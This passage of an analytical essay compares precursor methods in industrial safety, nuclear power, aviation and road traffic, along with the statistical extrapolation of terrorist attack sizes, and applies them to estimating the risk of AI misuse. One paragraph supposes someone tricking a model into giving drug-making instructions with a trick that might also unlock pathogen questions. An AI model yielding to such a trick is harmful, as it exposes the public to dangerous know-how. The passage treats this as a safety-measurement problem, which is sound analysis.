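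Injury trends give another reason to doubt that minor and serious events move together. In *A New Paradigm for Fatality Prevention*, Krause calculated that nonfatal injury rates in US industry fell by 51 percent between 1993 and 2007, while fatal injury rates fell by only 24 percent. Clients of Behavioral Science Technology, the safety consultancy Krause ran, had noticed similar patterns in their own figures. According to Krause's *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (2010), seven multinational companies, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Maersk, sponsored a study to find out why.

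The different rates of decline show that a given percentage fall in minor injuries need not bring the same fall in deaths, but they don't show why. Safety programmes may have concentrated on hazards that rarely kill, or employers may have become worse at recording minor injuries, which are much easier to leave out than deaths. Rebbitt cites Lessin and McQuiston, who attribute most of the difference between the two trends to poor reporting.

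*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, the fuller report of the seven-company study, describes data from 2008 and 2009 covering about a million workers and contractors. The researchers read 571 accounts of injuries and asked whether each event, if repeated, could realistically have caused death or a life-threatening or life-altering injury. On average, 21 percent could have, with a range of 10 to 36 percent across companies. The share would probably have been lower if the researchers had included ergonomic injuries such as strains.

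They then compared the causes of 55 cases that were or could have been serious with the causes of 35 that could not have been. Breakdowns in lifesaving rules and programmes accounted for 42 percent of the serious group and none of the other group. Human factors unrelated to those rules accounted for 11 percent of the serious group and 74 percent of the other group. In a larger sample of 457 cases, 126 involved activities such as operating mobile equipment or working at heights, and 114 of these were or could have been serious.

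The difference in causes partly results from how the researchers sorted the cases, which makes this comparison less convincing. Companies write lifesaving rules for tasks that can kill, so a case with no serious potential was unlikely to involve one. The researchers also judged potential from the circumstances of each case, then found that the circumstances of the two groups differed. Their statistical model sorted 78 percent of cases correctly, but labelling every case serious would have been right 70 percent of the time, because 319 of the 457 cases were in the serious group.

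The estimate that roughly four in five minor injuries had little potential to be serious is more useful because it doesn't depend on the comparison of causes and explains how a company could prevent many injuries but hardly any deaths. However, the study excluded fires and explosions that killed several people, so it provides no direct evidence about disasters.

### Why tests of common causes disagree

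Some researchers have found that minor and fatal accidents move in opposite directions. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. The study found a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and fatalities, so fewer reported incidents went with more deaths. Mendeloff and Burns found that US states with low rates of nonfatal injury in construction tended to have high fatality rates.

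Dekker and Pitzer treat the Finnish result as evidence against the common-cause hypothesis, but Wright points out that Saloniemi and Oksanen had no data on causes. They studied how accidents vary with the business cycle, using figures such as accident frequency, working hours, unemployment and the volume of building under construction. If employers had pressed workers harder to hide minor injuries in bad years, reported incidents could have fallen while deaths rose, even if both had the same causes. The result is a good reason to distrust low incident counts, but it doesn't establish what causes accidents.

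Wright compared causes directly, using 240 incidents at one British railway company. Seventeen had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused damage and 198 were near misses. Wright assigned causes to each incident from a list of 21, which included inattention, poor training and equipment failure, then compared each cause's share at the three levels of severity. Only three causes differed significantly. Inadequate training, faulty procedures and errors due to lack of knowledge each made up a larger share of the causes of deaths and injuries than of near misses.

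Wright called this qualified support for the common-cause hypothesis. The support is fairly weak, because with only 17 incidents in the most serious group, only a large difference would show up. The company's formal inquiries into serious accidents also went deeper than its investigations of near misses, and found an average of 4.6 causes per accident, against 2.9 per near miss. Poor training might therefore have contributed to many near misses without the investigators finding it.

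Later railway research also favoured the view that near misses and accidents have common causes. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) compared the two at one British company, and Yorio and Moore cite their work as finding consistent causes across levels of severity. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses in which trains passed red signals on Dutch railways.

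These studies could reach different answers because the Finnish one compared rates, while the railway ones compared causes. The choice of minor events also mattered. A train driver who passes a red signal is doing the same job whether or not a collision follows, so it makes sense that the causes are similar. By contrast, the safety researcher Andrew Hale found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant happened outside the chemical process, for example when people were walking around the plant or using the stairs.

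Data from blood transfusions support this explanation. In a study of 371 reported events that Wright describes, Kaplan, Battles and Mercer found no significant difference between the causes of events that did serious harm and those of near misses that could have done so, but they did find one at the lowest level of severity. The first result is weaker evidence because their very strict threshold for significance would have hidden all but large differences. But Yorio and colleagues report that Bellamy reached a similar conclusion from 23,000 serious reportable incidents, finding that minor incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard.

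### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel found that the company had relied mainly on personal injury rates to judge process safety, meaning the control of hazards such as fires, explosions and toxic releases. Improving injury rates had given BP false confidence that it was managing those hazards well.

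The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, reached a similar view. In a passage that Yorio and colleagues quote, it wrote that injury rates "do not effectively predict a facility's risk for a catastrophic event". It also advised regulators not to rely on traditional injury data when choosing which sites to inspect.

The board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and that liquid levels in the tower had been too high during most startups. The refinery had not investigated these events. They were much more closely related to the explosion than minor injuries were, but injury rates don't count releases that hurt nobody.

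Krause lists Texas City with other disasters, including the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and notes that low or improving injury rates preceded virtually all of them. But injury rates were improving in most of industry, so the same was true of many companies that had no disaster. A 1993 study by Tinline and a co-author is better evidence because it didn't start from a disaster and look back. They found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and escapes of hazardous material at chemical plants, either within companies or between them. Good injury figures at a refinery are therefore very weak evidence about its risk of exploding, and they are not a warning sign.

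### Choosing precursors by what they could have become

Fred Manuele, the safety specialist who traced the changes in Heinrich's wording, argued that managing minor incidents lowers only the rate of minor incidents. Rebbitt describes a reply by Paul Difford, who objected that no research had shown Heinrich to be wrong. But Difford conceded most of the practical point, since he doubted that fewer minor injuries would bring proportionally fewer major ones and questioned whether all incidents share causes. In Difford's view, Heinrich's real message was that investigators should look for common causes.

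The more constructive response is to keep studying small events but choose them by what they could have led to. Krause compares two workers with the same minor cut, one from brushing against a desk and the other from falling from a height. Only the fall is a precursor to a fatal accident, because a repeat could easily kill. Injury logs usually omit this distinction. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* gives the example of two broken feet, one from stepping on a rock in a car park and the other from being run over by a forklift. The official log records both the same way, so the report recommends adding a column for whether an injury could have been serious.

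Someone then has to judge how severe each incident could have been. In Wright's railway reporting system, staff rated their own incidents and classed a third of them as potentially fatal. Wright suspected that some people exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, or imagined every possible failure happening at once. A rating scale for the system's administrators also proved unreliable. Written decision rules worked better in the seven-company study, where raters agreed more than 90 percent of the time, although agreement doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

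Selecting events by potential severity can also give different results from selecting them by shared mechanism. Suppose two train drivers miss red signals because they are tired. One enters a junction where another train might be crossing, and the other is on a stretch where the track layout makes a collision impossible. Selecting by potential severity would keep only the first case, but the second is just as informative about why drivers miss signals. To estimate how often such mistakes kill, an analyst also needs to know how many happen at dangerous junctions. Hale's solution was to draw a separate pyramid for each type of accident, so that the events at the bottom are early stages of the sequence that leads to the disaster at the top.

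The same approach makes sense for AI misuse, where a signal is evidence about catastrophe to the extent that the two share a mechanism. A company's total count of policy violations is a bit like a refinery's injury rate. If most violations are scams and harassment, the company could halve the total without making a biological attack less likely. Counting only questions about biological weapons would help, but the company would still have to judge whether an answer would have removed a real obstacle for the person asking.

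An incident that could not have been catastrophic can still be worth investigating if it exposes a shared weakness. Suppose someone tricks a model into explaining how to make a recreational drug. That could never have caused mass deaths, but if the same trick works for questions about pathogens, the incident matters because, like the missed signal on the safe stretch of track, it reveals a fault in the safeguard. It doesn't show whether anyone who wants to exploit that fault has the materials or skill for an attack. A failed attempt to buy a dangerous pathogen might reveal something about access to materials, but little about whether the model's safeguards work.

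## Near-miss data in nuclear power, aviation and road traffic

The Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the most thorough attempt to judge precursors by what they could have led to. For each serious malfunction at an American nuclear power plant, analysts estimate the probability that it would have ended in core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats because cooling has failed. They add up these probabilities to measure how much danger the whole industry has been in. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme in 1979, shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

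### Scoring a reactor event

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the process starts with the reports that plants must file by law when safety equipment fails or something else goes seriously wrong. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory check the reports against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency pump, and discard about 85 percent. They discarded 141 of the 165 reports from 2024, and analysts examined the other 24, according to Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

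The analysts use a risk model of the particular plant. Each event tree in the model starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at every safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in core damage. The analysts calculate the probability at each branch using fault trees, which break a system down into its pumps, valves, power supplies and operator actions.

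To model a real event, the analysts mark everything that failed as failed and keep everything that worked, or wasn't needed, at its normal probability of failing. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls this a "failure memory" approach. They then recalculate the probability of core damage, allowing for repairs the crew could have made, and ask the plant's owner to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

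In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. One of its two emergency generators fails to start, but the other works and the reactor stays cool. Each generator normally fails one time in 50, and if both fail, the crew fails to restore power in time in one case in 20. Because one generator did fail, the storm's score is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. If both had started, the score would have been 1 in 50,000, assuming that the generators fail independently.

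Under the NRC's rule, analysts still count the chance that the second generator would have failed, even though it worked that night. They treat a harmless ending as only one of the ways the event could have gone, whereas NASA staff were reassured by foam strikes that did no harm.

Some events never disturb the reactor. If a test shows that an emergency pump has been broken for three months, the score is how much the broken pump raised the probability of core damage over those months. In general, an event is a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000.

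### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaking cracks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. During repairs, workers discovered that corrosion had eaten a cavity into the lid around one nozzle. Only a stainless-steel lining was left to hold in the reactor's pressure over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

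Two more faults came to light later that year. Debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump from which the emergency pumps draw water after a leak, and debris could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The three faults had existed together for at least a year. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that they had raised the probability of core damage over one year by 6 in 1,000.

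Most of this figure comes from a single sequence of events. The lid would have had to burst and cause a large leak, which normally has a probability of 5 in a million per year. For the corroded lid, the analysts used 3 in 100. The sump would then have had to clog (1 in 5), and the cooling system would have had to fail to cope with the blockage (4 in 5):

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

That is about four-fifths of the total. The rest comes from smaller leaks and other sequences.

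All three probabilities were estimates, not counts of past events. For the first, the NRC asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, then simulated whether the lining would have held. The figure for the sump was the middle of a range from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. The analysts gave no formal margin of error, but they reran the model with other assumptions. Changing only the sump assumptions moved the result from several in 1,000 to several in 100.

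They also ran the model with one fault at a time. The corroded lid alone gave a score of more than 1 in 10,000. The sump alone gave between a few in a million and a few in 100,000, and the pumps alone gave a few in a million. The sump and pumps are needed only after a leak, so their faults would have mattered little in a sound reactor, but the corroded lid made a large leak about 6,000 times as likely. Most of the danger came from the combination, which a log of three separate faults would not have shown.

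The score helped rank the event, but it came three years after the discovery. A task force investigating the causes concluded that the corrosion had been preventable. According to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors. Two similar cases had occurred in 1987, but nobody had acted on these precursors at Davis-Besse.

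### What the scores add up to

The NRC adds up each year's scores and divides the total by the reactors' combined operating time in years, which gives an index of core damage per reactor-year. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) compared this index with plant owners' own risk studies. From 1992 to 1997 the index averaged 1.3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and the owners' estimates averaged 6.2 in 100,000. For a hundred reactors, the first figure implies a core-damage accident about every 770 years and the second about every 160.

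Travers described the precursor index and the owners' estimates as consistent to within an order of magnitude, but did not think the precursors could verify the estimates. The index leaves out some kinds of accident and all events below the threshold, and it can count the same risk twice. It also varies widely between years, and was almost fifty times as high in 1994 as in 1997.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because the precursor scores come from risk models much like those behind the owners' studies. Reyes (2005) reported in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that the NRC's models and the owners' gave core-damage frequencies within 15 to 20 percent of each other. If both sets of models used a wrong failure rate for a backup pump, the two estimates could agree and still be wrong.

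Actual accidents provide only a rough check. Martz's *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998), which compares several ways of turning precursor scores into a frequency, notes that the error of each is unknown because the true frequency is unknown. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without core damage. The probability of that record is about 94 percent if the precursor index is right and 76 percent if the owners' average is right, so the record is only weak evidence for one over the other.

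The record does rule out much higher rates. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about ten core-damage accidents would have happened since then. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was fourteen times lower, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protective features and failures that were less closely linked.

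A count of precursors alone would not have shown this improvement, because there were more of them each year, though on average each was much less dangerous. Analysts found 58 in 1980 and 1981, or 29 a year, compared with about 15 a year over the previous eleven years. They used the same selection criteria for both periods, so a change in definitions doesn't explain the increase.

A few events account for most of the risk. Reyes found that seven of the 163 precursors between 1993 and 2004 contributed 74 percent of the total. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, both losses of outside power, contributed about 65 percent. If the NRC had missed those two, its count would have fallen by less than 3 percent but its risk estimate by almost two-thirds.

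Some of the worst faults also went unnoticed for decades. Four of the seven precursors that Reyes singled out were design problems at the Point Beach and D.C. Cook plants that had existed since construction but were discovered only in 1999 and 2001. Their discovery raised the estimated risk for earlier years. The number of low-scoring precursors was also rising at the time, but mostly because the NRC had begun to analyse more kinds of event.

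The programme is most convincing as a way to find gaps in the risk models. About 26 percent of the precursors between 1993 and 2004 involved a failure or disturbance that the plant's own model did not explicitly include. Engineers had studied these plants for decades and were not facing an adversary. A list of the ways someone might misuse AI is probably much less complete.

### Confidential reports from pilots

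In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

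The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of things that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so that people don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, provided it involved no crime or accident.

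The reports are confidential but not anonymous. NASA's analysts know who sent a report and can call to ask what happened, then remove the identifying details before adding it to a public database. Being able to call is an advantage over anonymous tips, because the most useful detail is often one the reporter didn't think to mention.

NASA warns that reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System can't show how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and the threat of a penalty encourages people to report violations more than other hazards. If 50 pilots report confusion over a runway sign, the confusion occurred at least 50 times, but the true number could be 60 or 6,000. The reports are good for finding causes, and a confusing sign can be repainted without knowing what share of incidents were reported.

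Ranking airlines by their number of non-fatal incidents can give a misleading picture of their safety. Barnett and Wang, in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), measured an airline's fatal risk as the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. Among major US airlines, those with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a slightly lower fatal risk.

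The result is strong enough to show that an airline's low incident count is poor evidence of a low risk of death, but it does not show that incidents make flying safer. Major airlines have so few fatal crashes that one more can greatly change an airline's fatality figure. An airline that encourages its staff to report problems may also have more incidents on record and fewer hidden dangers.

### The collision near Washington

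On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, published a preliminary report showing how many close encounters had preceded the collision.

Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 944,179 commercial flights to or from the airport. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Airliner pilots also received instructions from their collision-avoidance systems to climb or descend because of a helicopter at least once a month from 2011 to 2024.

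These numbers were in one sense a warning, and after the crash it looked like an obvious one, but a statistician who had only the count of 15,214 encounters and no collisions could have concluded very little. If one encounter in 5,000 led to a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. With some 4,700 encounters a year, the record could barely rule out a rate of one collision a year.

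The route layout was much more informative. A helicopter flying at the highest altitude its route allowed could pass as little as 75 feet below an airliner descending toward one of the runways. Helicopters sometimes flew above that limit, and at night the pilots had to spot each other by eye. Someone who mapped the 85 closest encounters could have seen, without estimating a conversion probability, that little more than luck and good eyesight kept the aircraft apart.

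The FAA had data on the precursors, but it left the helicopter route where it was until after the crash. More reports would have made little difference, because no one with authority over the route had looked at the pattern and changed the route in response.

### Near-crashes on the road

Road traffic offers a better test of whether near misses predict accidents, because crashes are common. Traffic engineers have long counted conflicts, in which two road users would collide if neither braked or swerved. *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (Migletz, Glauz and Bauer, 1985) found that conflict counts at junctions could predict the number of crashes about as well as past crash records. This is useful at a new junction, which has no crash record.

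In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about a hundred cars with cameras and sensors and recorded how people drove them for roughly a year. They found 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake or steer sharply to avoid a collision, and there were about 11 for every crash.

Using these recordings, Guo, Klauer and colleagues found in *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (2010) that drivers and conditions with more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. They found no evidence that the two had different causes. Including near-crashes made estimates of how much different factors raise a driver's risk more precise, but also consistently too low.

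The definition of a near-crash may explain part of this bias. An event counts as a near-crash only if someone reacts in time, so the data leave out many cases where a driver was looking at a phone and never saw the car ahead. A study that relies on near-crashes will therefore tend to underestimate the danger of anything that stops people from reacting.

Ronald Knipling, a specialist in truck safety, raised a more fundamental objection in *Naturalistic Driving Events: No Harm, No Foul, No Validity* (2015). He argued that the events in such studies differ in kind from the crashes that hurt people. Sensors pick out hard braking and sudden swerves, which are common in busy traffic and usually harmless. Serious truck crashes have a different mix of causes and circumstances. A driver who falls asleep on an empty road at night may run off it without braking, and so produce no near-crash.

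Guo's results don't resolve this objection. Most of the 69 crashes were so minor that nobody reported them to the police, so the results show that near-crashes resemble minor crashes, but not that they resemble fatal ones. Knipling's argument doesn't make near-crashes useless, though. Near misses at a junction can be a good guide to collisions there, as the study of conflicts found, even if pooling every hard stop in the country reveals little about deaths.

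Some researchers try to bridge the gap with extreme value theory, which estimates the frequency of collisions from how closely vehicles miss each other.

### How people respond to near misses

Knowing about a near miss can also make people more willing to take risks. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one task, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through dangerous weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on than those without that information.

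The near miss changed how dangerous the odds of damage felt to the participants, even though they knew the odds and the near miss did not alter them. In another experiment, three managers of space missions had made the same decisions. People judged the manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as the one whose mission had simply succeeded, and more favourably than the one whose mission had failed.

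A harmless outcome can justify more confidence when people are unsure of the odds, but these participants knew the odds. The size of the effect may not carry over to real organisations, because the participants were not experienced mission controllers facing the loss of a real spacecraft. However, the pattern fits what happened at NASA before both shuttle disasters.

The effect depends on how people see the event. Tinsley and Dillon, working with Cronin, found in later experiments that people became more willing to take risks after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, but more cautious after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. A homeowner whose street stayed dry in a hurricane may drop their flood insurance, while one who learns that a falling tree missed a neighbour's car by inches is more likely to keep it.

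In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley looked for the same pattern in real companies. Using records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines had fewer accidents after learning from earlier ones, both their own and competitors'. Airlines also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those with no clear sign of danger.

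That is a serious limitation, because how dangerous a near miss looks is a poor guide to how much it matters. The clogged sump at Davis-Besse harmed nobody and would have looked like a housekeeping problem to most people. The NRC's method partly corrects this bias, because analysts have to calculate what could have happened whether or not the event looks alarming.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the same mistake. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible follows, the company takes this as proof that the model and the safety tests were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. The paper's evidence consists of case studies of past disasters rather than measurements of AI companies, so the claim is plausible but largely untested. The paper also recommends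 a reporting system for AI modelled on aviation's.

### Why precursors work better in these fields

Road researchers can check near-crashes against thousands of real crashes. Nuclear engineers have almost no accidents to check against, so they rely on knowing that a reactor needs water and power, how each system supplies them, and roughly how often each pump fails. If a field lacks both accidents and a good model of how they happen, its precursors are weak evidence of how likely an accident is.

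A pump's record over the past decade is a reasonable guide to next year because the pump and its job stay much the same. Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs consistent reporting rules and selection criteria, and a way to distinguish real improvement from the effects of changes in its own methods. AI companies replace their models several times a year and may change their filters even more often.

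People in these fields are also willing to report what went wrong, or can be made to. Pilots who report get protection from penalties. Nuclear plants have NRC inspectors permanently on site who would notice a missing report, and Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. People planning an attack, however, have every reason to hide, and a promise of immunity would not get them to file confidential reports reliably.

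The NRC's precursor programme leaves out security-related reports, so it doesn't score deliberate acts such as an intrusion at the fence. This is sensible, since a fault tree can include a pump's failure rate, but an intruder may choose a day when the pump is already broken. However, it means that the best example of turning precursors into probabilities excludes the kind of event most like misuse.

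AI companies can more easily copy the part that deals with safeguards. If a company found that its filter for biological weapons requests had stopped working for a week, it could report the failure the way a plant reports a broken pump, whether or not anyone had exploited it. Following the NRC's rule, analysts would mark the filter as failed and ask which barriers remained between a user and a weapon. They could run their own tests of the model's other safeguards. For the rest, such as getting hold of a pathogen and knowing how to work with it, they would need evidence about people who have tried.

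## Statistical extrapolation from small events to large ones

Engineers with fifty years of river records can estimate the height of a flood that comes once in two hundred years. They work out how often the river reached each height, fit a curve to the higher readings, and extend the curve beyond the largest flood on record. Statisticians call the pattern of how often events of each size occur a severity distribution. The method is attractive for AI misuse because it needs no fault tree or conversion probability. But it needs a record of smaller harmful events, and it assumes that the largest events come from the same process as the rest.

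### Curves with heavy tails

Earthquakes, wars and forest fires roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Above some minimum size m, the formula is:

share of events of size x or more = (x/m)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. Suppose 1,000 attacks have each killed at least ten people, and α is 2.4. Each tenfold increase in the death threshold then divides the number of attacks by 10^1.4, or about 25. About 40 of the attacks should have killed at least 100 people, and one or two at least 1,000. The expected number that killed at least 10,000 is 0.06, even if no recorded attack came close to that size.

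Under a power law, an enormous event can be a normal part of the pattern. Human heights don't follow a power law, because they cluster around an average. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, imagine that Americans' heights did follow one, with the same average as now. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

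Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, offers a more flexible curve. Above a high enough threshold u, the tails of many different distributions look like a generalised Pareto distribution:

share of events above u that exceed x = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. Event size has a maximum if ξ is negative and no maximum if ξ is positive. In the positive case, a higher ξ makes huge events more common. The power law is a special case.

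*Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* used a closely related curve for deaths from pneumonia and influenza between 1979 and 2011. It estimated a 3 percent chance each year of exceeding the highest death rate in the data. This estimate is reasonable if future winters resemble those in the record, but it doesn't cover the arrival of a new virus.

*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) notes that the physics of small and large earthquakes is fundamentally the same, which gives seismologists good reason to think that both come from the same process. For human violence, this assumption is much like the common-cause hypothesis, but it is more demanding because a single curve must also describe how often events of every size occur.

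### How surprising was 11 September?

Clauset and colleagues studied 10,878 terrorist attacks since 1968 that killed or injured someone. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the death tolls fitted a power law with an exponent (α) of 2.38. The pattern also appeared for different types of weapon and persisted after the Cold War ended. The researchers concluded that the largest attacks are not statistical outliers and should not need a qualitatively different explanation. The data support the first claim better than the second, since different mechanisms can produce very similar curves.

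Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 or more people, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They fitted a curve to the death tolls of 13,274 deadly attacks, leaving out 11 September so that it could not influence the result. The deadliest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, so they had to extend the curve to more than five times the size of anything in the data.

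The simplest version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. With an α of 2.4, the expected share of these that kill at least 2,749 people is 274.9^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size, or a 32 percent chance of at least one.

The main results came from refitting the curve to thousands of random resamples of the data to measure how much the answer depended on which attacks happened to occur. The analysis also included two other heavy-tailed curves.

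| Curve | Probability of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Statistical tests could not show which curve fit best. The curves are close together at sizes where there are many attacks and diverge where there are none, so analysts who agree about the data can differ threefold on the probability of a catastrophe. The estimate also depended on the choice of data. A second database gave 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. For attacks in rich countries, the estimate was 3 percent when the method set the starting point and 23 percent when the analysis included only attacks with at least ten deaths.

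Almost all these estimates are high enough to support their main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not extremely unlikely given the historical record. Forecasting is harder because it also requires a guess about how many attacks there will be. For 2012 to 2021, they estimated a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack this large if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent if there were 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent if there were 10,000. No attack in those years killed that many people, but that is weak evidence about the method, since the forecasts for 2,000 attacks a year had put the chance below 50 percent.

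The forecasts also assume that the share of attacks that are severe stays the same, which the earlier study gives some reason to doubt. Clauset and colleagues found that terrorism had grown mostly through less severe attacks, while the most severe ones had not become noticeably more frequent. If AI misuse behaved similarly, a surge in minor incidents could greatly raise the forecast probability of a catastrophe without changing the actual probability much.

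A short record can mislead even when the count is exact. White (2013), in a response to Clauset and Woodard, gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. There had been none by 1864, so a forecast from history alone would have been zero for the next 40 years, but three presidents were killed in that time. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on those 40 years would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

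### Where the tail begins

An analyst has to decide how large an event must be before it counts as evidence about the largest ones. A low threshold may let in mostly irrelevant data, while a high one may leave too few events to fit a curve.

Reich and Porter (2013) showed how much this choice matters by fitting the generalised Pareto distribution to the same attacks. They estimated the probability of an attack the size of 11 September at 9 percent using the 853 attacks that killed more than ten people, 1 percent using the 102 that killed more than 50, and almost zero using the 33 that killed more than 100. They asked whether the 853 attacks are really comparable to 11 September, and gave rainfall in the southern United States as an analogy. Most rain there comes from ordinary thunderstorms, but extreme rainfall comes mostly from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms are a questionable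 guide to the extremes.

The comparison is a good one, but Clauset and Woodard's lowest estimate deserves little trust because it depends on 33 attacks, and a planner who believed it would have dismissed something that did happen. Their *Rejoinder* (2013) argues that flexible curves are more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that a simple power law offers some protection against this. It also concedes that statisticians have no clear answer to how to choose the threshold, since changing it also changes the amount of data.

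Mohler (2013) questioned whether the power law is physically plausible. With an α of 2.4, there is a 5 percent chance that the largest attack in a record of this length would kill more than about 12,000 people, and a 1 percent chance that it would kill more than 37,000. It is hard to see how anyone could kill that many people with knives or guns, so for those weapons the curve must bend downward somewhere. Mohler fitted a separate curve to the deadliest bombings, and the estimated chance of a bombing on the scale of 11 September fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent. However, Mohler chose the bending point by eye, and only 43 bombings lay beyond it.

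Even the wide intervals in the table may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data, where they knew the true probability. A 90 percent interval should contain that probability 90 percent of the time. The intervals did so about that often or slightly more in four of the six set-ups, but only 64 and 71 percent of the time in the other two.

Gill (2013) pointed out that these databases mostly leave out attacks that the plotters cancelled or the authorities thwarted, a problem that matters more for near misses. A foiled plot that might have killed 5,000 people adds nothing to the curve. Clauset and Woodard acknowledged that their probabilities therefore depend on past prevention efforts. If those efforts weakened, the same number of plots could produce more large attacks than the curve predicts.

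This also limits how well the method applies to AI misuse. A refused query has no death toll, so it can't be a point on a severity curve, and nobody has a record of hundreds of deadly AI-assisted attacks to use instead.

### Large events with causes of their own

The physicist Didier Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, uses the term dragon-kings for extreme events that are too large to fit the curve for smaller events. He argues that a mechanism that is absent or barely active in smaller events amplifies them. For example, a material under strain gives off small bursts of sound as tiny cracks form, and the energies of these bursts follow a power law. When the material snaps, it releases many times more energy than the largest burst before it.

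Stock market crashes show how an analyst can miss such a mechanism. The Nasdaq fell 10 percent in one day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If each day were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have occurred several times in recent decades, because in a crash one day's losses make further losses more likely. An analyst who studied only single days would greatly underestimate the risk of such a crash, even with accurate figures for those days.

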